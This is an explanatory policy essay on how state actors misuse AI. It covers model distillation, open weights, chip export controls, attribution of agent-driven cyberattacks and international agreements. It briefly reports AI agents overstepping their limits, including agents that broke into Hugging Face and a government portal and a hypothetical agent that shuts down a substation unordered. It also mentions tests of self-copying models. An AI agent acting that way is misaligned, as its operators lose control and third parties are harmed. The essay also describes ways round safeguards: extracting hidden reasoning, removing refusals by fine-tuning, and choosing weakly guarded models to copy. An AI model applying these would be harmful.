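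The teacher's reasoning is more useful to the student than its final answer, because it shows how to work through a problem. AI companies therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and distillers try to extract it. In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that told its Gemini model to write its thinking in the user's language. The aim was apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name any company but said such attempts came from private firms and researchers around the world.

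The campaigns in Anthropic's September report were far larger. Anthropic attributes them to seven laboratories based in China and gives totals for five.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
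| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the campaigns ran for all three months. Most of the traffic came through resellers that opened thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. Of the other two laboratories, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service behind a shell company, apparently to collect such records.

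According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers. The customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, unknowingly sent an American company a request to analyze one person's movements from surveillance cameras in Chengdu.

### What the accused companies reply

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. In September the NSA, the FBI and a third US agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and none of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen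 and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of a double standard. Its position is awkward because music publishers are suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). Anthropic says the training was fair use. Whether distillation is unfair matters less here than whether it happened and whether it removes safeguards.

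Part of the evidence that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models is weak. Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude, but a model can learn to do that from the many Claude conversations on the internet. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before K3 and was offline for at least two of those weeks, so it could have contributed only to the last stage of K3's training. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers said the claim lacked evidence.

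The best evidence comes from anonymous sources familiar with the Chinese companies. They told Reuters that American defences against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model and had slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If they are right, distillation mattered a good deal to both companies. Moonshot's reply could still be partly true, since a model can benefit from both a better architecture and another model's answers.

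The Chinese state's role is less clear. The US agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered them. According to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*, China has opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot for sending users' data to Claude.

### Why safeguards do not transfer

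Distillation matters for misuse because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. The original company's classifiers, monitoring and bans don't cover the new model. The new model could learn to refuse if its training data included refusals, but a developer who wants useful answers has little reason to keep them. Anthropic's research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied conversations contain little about either.

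According to Anthropic, Zhipu deliberately tried to copy other models' hacking ability. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, it made hacking exercises from public databases of software flaws. It first tried to learn from Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then had another American company's best model solve the exercises and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu's employees chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Strong safeguards can protect a model from copying as well as direct misuse, but copiers need only one capable model without them.

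Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it responds, and stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the reasoning. It also tries to trace resellers' accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against the whole campaign at once. One laboratory had tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and then used on a large scale the few that worked.

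The US agencies suggest that companies secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. This could ruin a student model trained on those answers, and its developer wouldn't know which ones to discard. But The Next Web points out that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and have no way to know. That could be dangerous for a hospital or a security team.

Governments could also punish the copying with trade restrictions and financial sanctions. Just Security proposes both, and argues that technical defences will not deter Chinese laboratories. In June 2026, however, the US government held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the move (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

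### How good the downloadable models are

A government does not need to steal or copy a model if it can download one that is strong enough. The Insider reports that when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, including programming, and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, the best open-weight model was only months behind the best closed ones. Benchmarks may overstate its ability, since a distilled model can do well on tasks like those it was trained on and worse on unfamiliar ones.

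K3's size limits who can run it. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter the weights alone would fill

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips.

Compression could roughly halve the number of chips needed. A ministry or a criminal group with money could rent that many, but most individuals would have to use a smaller model. The Qwen model that copied itself most often in Palisade's experiment needs only one data-centre chip.

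Attackers already use both open and closed models. The hacker in Unit 42's case ran an agent on DeepSeek, exploit_agent could use local and commercial models, and Mali's phone surveillance platform runs on local ones. But many of the attackers in Anthropic's reports used false identities or stolen keys to reach Claude when they could have downloaded a model for free. Claude must have had some advantage over the free models, such as greater ability or easier setup. As open models improve, that advantage shrinks, and closed models' safeguards provide less protection.

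### The dispute over open weights

In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House of Representatives' Homeland Security and China committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. That equipment spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it then cost billions of dollars. The chairmen also warn that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contracts.

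Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the security part of this case vague because any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. He takes the economic part more seriously. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

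The report is mainly about what Chinese models might do to the Americans who use them, and is less relevant to what a hostile operator might do with a downloaded model. Its recommendations, for example, include a national programme to build American open-weight models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This would make American companies less dependent on China, but would also give hostile operators another strong model to download.

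The case for open weights is strongest for people who can't do their work with closed models. When Anthropic's filter blocked the analysis of a worm, a defender with a local model could have continued, and would not have had to send a client's confidential files to another company. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally or how easily its safeguards can be removed. Palisade needed open-weight models to test whether a model can copy itself.

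Countries without a leading laboratory have a further reason to run their own models: a foreign government cannot switch off a model that users have already downloaded. When the US export controls of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline, a hospital in Brazil that relied on it would have lost access overnight.

These benefits are real, but a developer can't recall or fix copies of an open model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. An open release matters most to those who couldn't otherwise get an equally good model, including small defenders and sanctioned states. For models well behind the leading ones, the benefit to defenders probably outweighs the added harm, because attackers already have similar models. That argument is much weaker for a model that is better at hacking or biology than anything its users could get before.

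### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers could release open models more safely if users could not remove the safeguards. Ordinary refusals are easy to remove. In 2023, researchers at Palisade removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 by training the model on a small set of examples in which it complied with harmful requests.

A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, with little loss of other abilities. They then tried to teach the models that knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood.

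Filtering the training data makes misuse harder for an individual, who would have to find and prepare the missing material. It hinders a government much less, because a government has its own scientists and documents and can train the model for longer. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool might do this by itself. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model that knows how to find and fix software flaws knows most of what it takes to exploit them. Removing that knowledge would take away much of the model's value to programmers.

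### Controlling chips and rented computing

A government that wants a leading model without relying on anyone else's must train it from scratch, which requires a very large number of advanced chips. Most of these chips are American designs, so the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls by moving some chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

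Export controls had a large gap. A company in Beijing could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, so the chips themselves never entered China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats such remote access much like a shipment. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains how it works:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These include China, Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
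- The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.
- The rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models on behalf of a company from a restricted country.
- Most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence, because the US government considers these countries likely transit points for China.

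Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the rule had not yet had its full effect by early December.

The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model of December 2024 at $5.6 million, based on a price of $2 for an hour on one chip, which implies 2.8 million chip-hours. On 750 similar chips, that would take

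2,800,000 ÷ 750 = 3,733 hours, or about five months.

A company could therefore stay under the limit and still train a model like DeepSeek's from two years ago, though the US agencies say the $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. Training a rival to today's best models would take far longer.

Running a finished model is much easier than training one. The same 750 chips could hold 21 copies of Kimi K3, and each copy can serve many agents at once. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company might also rent chips from several unconnected ones. Splitting the work this way would badly hamper training, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would hardly affect separate agents.

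### Smuggling and location checks

Customer checks do not help if someone lies about where the chips are going. In November 2026 the US government moved to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with ties to Nvidia, and six others because of the risk that chips would reach unauthorised users. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the investigation began in 2024 and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The criminal investigation has not established how many chips, if any, went to China. Kratsios has said that Moonshot acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used such chips in Thailand, but The Insider's account includes no published proof.

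Even if the suspicions are correct, the case shows how slow enforcement is. The blacklisting came almost two years, possibly longer, after the investigation began, and Moonshot releases a major model about every six months.

Location verification could speed this up. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

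distance = 300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer.

Members of Congress proposed requiring such checks in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could show a chip's location. A smuggler can still disconnect a chip so that it never replies, which alerts the seller but does not bring the chip back. A location check also can't show who is using a chip, so it would not have flagged the Malaysian data centre. Effective control requires checking customers as well as locations, because customer checks alone would miss a server in an undeclared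 warehouse in Shenzhen.

### How much delay the controls buy

The controls seem to be slowing Chinese developers. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new rule could delay the release until 2027, according to The Business Times. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation first hurts the refinement of existing models, while limits on computing hurt the long training runs behind new ones.

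If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Someone who always downloads the latest one would then be about three months further behind, as long as new models still come as close to the leaders as before. The controls therefore also slow down states such as Iran and North Korea, which can download Chinese models without training their own.

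Three months, like the head start that AI companies give defenders, helps only those who can find and fix flaws in that time. It does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

The delay may also shrink. Zhipu says a better design lets GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in late November, match models three to four times its size. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, and that 2027 will be a critical year for showing whether its own chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will lose much of its influence over what Chinese developers train.

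Chip controls were not meant to restrain the governments that impose them. The United States can train or buy the strongest models, and no export rule limits how it uses them at home or abroad.

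## Attribution, deterrence and international rules

When company safeguards and chip controls don't prevent misuse, governments can still try to deter it through punishment or agree on limits with their rivals. AI agents complicate the three things governments need to punish a state for an attack: evidence of who carried it out, a legal link between those people and the state, and a penalty severe enough to affect the state.

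### What it takes to hold a state responsible

Investigators begin with technical traces such as servers, malware, working hours, language and mistakes, and compare them with earlier operations. At best, this identifies the group that carried out the operation. Whether a government is responsible for that group's actions is a legal question.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001. Governments have not turned them into a treaty, but courts treat many of them as existing law. A state is responsible if conduct breaches one of its international obligations and the law attributes that conduct to the state. The main grounds for attribution are:

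- The state's own organs, such as its army or intelligence service, did it.
- A private group did it on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later adopted a private act as its own, as Iran did after students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979.

"Control" is a demanding test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their crimes because it had not controlled the specific operations in which the rebels committed them. Many state-linked hacking groups would not meet this test. A government may still be at fault for its own inaction if it knowingly lets such groups use its territory to harm another state.

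Governments also disagree about which cyberattacks break international law. France holds that an attack with effects on French territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain has argued that there is no separate rule of this kind for cyber operations, so a victim must show something more serious, such as coercive interference in its affairs. Spying is even harder to challenge because international law barely restricts it.

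A victim state may always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats. If another state is responsible for a breach of international law, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts such as disabling the attacker's servers. Countermeasures must be proportionate, avoid force and aim to make the other state stop or pay compensation. A state that takes them against the wrong target violates international law.

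### How agents blur the evidence

Investigators used to treat great skill as a sign of a state, because few others could find new flaws or attack many targets at once. AI agents weaken this inference. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a particular spy agency is behind an attack. They then find that the attacker used a method that the agency has mastered but only one in 20 of the other suspects could use. This multiplies the odds by 20, raising the probability to 83 percent (20 to 4). If agents let half of the other suspects use the method, the odds only double, and the probability rises to 33 percent (2 to 4).

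Shared tools also make attribution harder. Storm-0940, Vapor Panda and ordinary thieves have all used ARTEX, so finding it on a server does little to identify who rented the server. An agent can also work through the night and write in any language, so working hours and spelling mistakes are less useful clues.

But agents also leave many written records. Dream reconstructed the Taiwan operation from the system's own files, and CrowdStrike recovered an operator's Chinese-language instructions. Companies that run closed models hold further records, which is how Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's work in detail. An intelligence service that runs its own model and deletes its logs leaves neither kind of evidence. Agents may therefore help investigators identify careless attackers but make the most capable ones harder to identify.

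They also make it easier for a government to blame someone else for its attacks. The Iranian unit Shahid Kaveh claims some of its attacks through invented activist groups, including CyberAv3ngers and Soldiers of Solomon, according to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the French government's report on the refrigeration attack. Vapor Panda attacked 200 organisations in 14 countries from a single controller. Until recently, few people would have believed a handful of volunteers who claimed an attack on that scale.

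### Who answers for a step the agent chose

Suppose a military intelligence service tells an AI agent to map another country's power grid, and the agent shuts down a substation to test its access without being ordered to. The service can't pass responsibility on to the agent, because international law does not treat software as a person. Under the closest existing rule, a state is responsible for what its officials do in that role, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The same reasoning seems to extend to software that an official starts.

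The case is less clear if a private group runs the agent with a government's support. The court's test depends on whether the state controlled the particular operation, but here not even the group chose it. A victim could argue that directing the group to launch the agent is enough. The government could reply that it supported spying and never controlled any sabotage.

Some rules also depend on purpose. A blackout that no human intended is hard to call coercion, although it may still violate sovereignty. Criminal liability usually requires that a person intended the harm or knowingly risked it, so prosecutors would want to know what the commander had been told about how the agent behaved in tests.

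The question of state responsibility arises more often with private companies' agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States is not responsible for such breaches merely because OpenAI is American. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held "the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" responsible for the Hugging Face breach. He has also rejected AI developers' requests for legal immunity, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

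Supplying a model is different from running an agent. Bessent says the attackers in France used a Chinese model, which Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* questions. Even if he is right, China would not be responsible for the sabotage unless it had knowingly helped with it, and publishing a model for anyone to download is far from knowingly helping.

### France's evidence against Iran

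France formally blamed Shahid Kaveh on 9 November 2026, four weeks after the sabotage of the refrigeration systems. That was faster than in July, when the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) blamed Russia's security service for spying on the armed forces ministry's email accounts since 2017.

CERT-FR's report gives four pieces of evidence. The Paris prosecutor added the Iranian internet addresses, according to Cotidianul's *Franța acuză Iranul pentru atacul asupra frigiderelor din supermarketurile franceze*.

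| Evidence | Why it points to the unit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The attack servers also scanned Schneider Electric equipment | The unit had scanned such equipment in the same way since at least April | The method uses a common industrial protocol, Modbus, on its standard port |
| The attackers found targets with FOFA, a Chinese-made scanning tool | The unit habitually uses it | So do many other people |
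| The website CyberbanNews publicised the attack on 13 October | It is the unit's propaganda outlet | An outlet can celebrate someone else's attack |
| Traces of Farsi | The unit's members speak it | Easy to plant |
| Internet addresses of devices in Iran | The unit is based there | Attackers can route traffic through other people's devices |

Together these clues make an ordinary criminal an unlikely culprit. They do less to rule out an impostor who had studied the unit and would try to reproduce all of them. The unit had claimed a campaign in March and April that hit Israeli refrigeration equipment, which supports France's case. France's intelligence services took part in the investigation and may have stronger evidence that they can't publish without exposing their sources. In that case, other governments have to decide how far they trust France.

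If Shahid Kaveh did carry out the attack, it would be legally straightforward to attribute it to Iran. The unit belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, an organ of the Iranian state, so there is no need to prove that Iran controlled a private group. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told The Irish Times (*The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks*) that a third state could have hired the unit, and that the targets looked more typical of Russia. Iran would still be responsible for its own unit, although Russia might share the responsibility if it had hired the unit.

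### France's response

France summoned Iran's ambassador on 10 November to protest. The Paris prosecutor requested international arrest warrants. Boursorama's *Cyberattaque contre des frigos* (2026) reports two warrants, but Khaleej Times' *France accuses IRGC of cyberattack on supermarket fridges, summons Iran ambassador* (2026) reports warrants for the unit's leader and two deputies. The Irish Times also names three men, including Hamid Reza Lashgarian, who US intelligence believes heads the Guards' entire cyber command. None is likely to face trial unless he travels to a country willing to arrest him.

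Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot asked France's European partners for sanctions, which could include entry bans and asset freezes, according to La Gazette France's *La France fourbit sa riposte contre l'Iran après la cyberattaque*. On 16 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, announced that the EU was preparing a package. According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026), all 27 member states must agree to it, and Kallas did not give a date or name its targets.

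Barrot also said that France would take measures it would not disclose. Hindustan Times' *France summons Iran envoy over cyberattack on supermarket refrigerators, warns of retaliation* interprets this as a warning of possible cyber retaliation. HeadTopics' *France Summons Iranian Ambassador Over Supermarket Fridge Cyberattacks* reports that France called the sabotage contrary to international law. France would have to establish that the sabotage broke international law to justify countermeasures.

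The public part of France's response to the sabotage of 700 sites was mild. The measures Barrot announced did not include an expulsion. By contrast, in August France had expelled two Iranian embassy employees after Iranian security services attacked two French embassy staff in Iran, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Expulsion of two employees of the Iranian Embassy in France* (2026).

### Did it deter anyone?

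Earlier penalties did not prevent the attack. Two of the three wanted men had been under US sanctions since 2024. The EU put the Revolutionary Guards on its terrorist list in February 2026. In March it froze the assets of Emennet Pasargad, an Iranian company that had taken over advertising billboards during the Paris Olympics, according to Help Net Security's *EU sanctions Chinese company behind 65,000-device hack* (2026). According to CERT-FR, the company is another name for a second cyber unit of the Guards. The sanctions France now wants are largely of the same kind, and would target a government that has been at war with the United States since February and has little trade with Europe left to lose.

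It is too early to say whether the new response has worked. The second wave of attacks, on 2 November, came a week before France blamed Iran, so it can't show whether the response deterred anyone, and nobody has officially established who was behind it. In early December CyberAv3ngers was targeting water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. The unit may have decided to leave France alone, but the United States was already one of its main targets, so this activity doesn't show that it did.

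Barrot said he wanted to deter anyone "in Iran or elsewhere" who might think of repeating the attack. Secret retaliation may deter the Iranian officers who suffer it, but it cannot deter governments elsewhere that never hear of it.

Gil Messing of the security company Check Point told The Irish Times that the attack was not very sophisticated but sent "a very strong message". An attacker who wants to send a message must let the victim guess who sent it but leave enough doubt to make a harsh response difficult. Better attribution removes that doubt, but the victim may still be unwilling to respond. Taking refrigeration controllers off the public internet also deters attackers, because their attacks become likely to fail, and it works even when no one knows who they are.

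### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Other proposals try to deter states from building dangerous AI in the first place. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best known in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. It has four premises:

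1. AI far beyond human ability would let its owner dominate every other state, or would escape control and endanger them all. Rivals therefore can't afford to let the project succeed.
2. Rivals can find out in time that a state is close.
3. They can stop it, because the project depends on large, vulnerable data centres.
4. They will carry out the threat, and the state knows it.

A rival can escalate from spying to covertly corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally to bombing the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to one another, and to build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

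The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side in the Cold War would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. In both cases, a state holds back because of what its rival could do. But nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival's project succeeds, based on an estimate of the project's progress. The penalty is also much smaller, because a state that loses a data centre can build another and hide it better.

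States' estimates of each other's AI progress are poor. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States led China in AI by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Benchmarks in July had put the Chinese model Kimi K3 only months behind. If the leading country's own estimates vary this much, its rivals may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Progress will be even harder to track if it comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect.

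The conditions also have to hold together. If there is a 70 percent chance that a rival notices in time, a 70 percent chance that it can stop the project if it notices, and a 70 percent chance that it dares to, the chance of successful sabotage is

0.7³ = 34 percent.

A state that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds might accept those odds.

Sabotage risks escalation even when it works. The victim may not know whether a failed training run was caused by a bug, a criminal attack or the first move in a war. A nuclear-armed state might treat the bombing of its data centres as an armed attack. Victims can also learn from sabotage. Sanam Vakil of the think tank Chatham House cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, as an attack Iran learned from.

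Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that threats won't restrain terrorists, who may have no data centre to lose and may welcome retaliation. They instead propose nonproliferation, which means keeping chips, model weights and dangerous abilities from terrorists. But this depends on safeguards against theft and safeguards for open-weight models, and both are incomplete.

MAIM also covers only a narrow part of malicious use. A state can use AI to spy, sabotage freezers and monitor its own citizens without making a bid for dominance. MAIM gives rival states a reason to stop a future superintelligence, but no comparable reason to stop these activities.

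### UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts had until the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group's mandate did not specify whether the agreement would be binding, so governments would still have had to negotiate and ratify a treaty even if the group completed its draft. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026.

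The most widely supported approach would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in keeping with the laws of war and restrict the rest, for example by limiting the area they search, the time they operate and the kinds of target they attack. The ICRC has proposed going further by banning all autonomous weapons that target people.

Checking compliance would be hard. Inspectors can count missile silos, but after they leave, an army could change a drone's software settings in minutes. States could require weapons to keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike, and investigate suspicious attacks. A drone that destroys itself would have to transmit its record first, which jamming may prevent.

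Russia, the United States and India have resisted a binding treaty, arguing mainly that the existing laws of war are enough. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In late 2025, more than 150 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution urging the experts to finish their work, but Russia and the United States voted against it.

The supporters could write a treaty without the objectors, as states did for landmines in 1997. States destroyed tens of millions of mines under that treaty, which also made using mines shameful in much of the world. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure in any country that thought its enemy had them.

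### Military exemptions in AI laws

Most binding AI rules exclude military and intelligence uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

The effect of the AI Act's national security exemption is clearest with surveillance. The Act bans some kinds of social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places. An intelligence service that runs the same software exclusively for national security is exempt from both rules. If the police later use its system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies. Human rights law and the laws of war apply throughout, but they don't require the testing and documentation that the Act requires for high-risk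 civilian systems.

Governments defend the exemption by pointing out that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and that a law written for civilian products is poorly suited to war. Civil liberties groups object that governments decide what counts as national security and can stretch the term to cover protesters or journalists.

Ending the exemption would extend the Act's bans to intelligence services, but the Act's ordinary regulators could hardly enforce them because they can't inspect secret systems. Judges, parliamentary committees or inspectors with security clearance could enforce the bans. They would need access to a system's settings as well as its written rules, because an operator can switch off a warrant check, as happened in Mali.

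### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to discuss the dangers directly. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that they also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

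The channel would be meant to stop an accident from becoming a conflict, and would not forbid anything. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that breaks into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

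An early warning would help a victim that might otherwise mistake a runaway agent for an act of war. But a government behind a deliberate attack could send the same kind of warning to pass the attack off as an accident. The agent's logs could help show whether the attack was deliberate, but sharing them might expose secret methods, and a government could edit them before handing them over.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

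Taken literally, Bessent's version forbids very little. A general's order to begin an offensive would count as human involvement, even if a swarm of drones then picked every person it killed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to say what counts as a major operation, how much human participation is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Any approval would take place inside a secure headquarters, where the other side couldn't see it.

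The understanding may still have some value, because neither leader wants software to start a war without him. It resembles the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are easiest to keep where breaking them would bring little advantage. They are weakest for fast battlefield decisions, where commanders have the most to gain from delegating them to software.

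Neither government openly objects to the talks, but Trump has set limits on them. He told reporters in September that the United States would not slow down, and that he did not want to open up its technology to China while the United States was ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The two governments have more room to agree on criminals and terrorists, whom both fear. Bessent wants the next protocols to cover these groups' use of hacking and biological weapons, as well as uncontrollable agents.

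### The Manchester Compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

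How much this would forbid depends on wording that governments have not yet negotiated. A strict version could prohibit developers from letting AI systems train their successors without human approval, while a weak one could require only that a person remain formally in charge. Independent checks are the most useful part for compliance, since outside testers could examine a company's models and incident records. The checks would be much less useful for military systems unless governments let testers into secret facilities, and the exemptions in existing AI laws suggest that most governments would refuse.

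Trump's refusal to slow down makes American support for a strict version unlikely. British politicians also disagree about whether international principles should come before a domestic AI bill. Burnham has indicated that they should, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September, as Business Quarter reported in December 2026. Waiting would delay a law that could bind companies in Britain whether or not the G20 agrees.

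The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, whose participation matters most for the strongest models, but not Iran or North Korea.
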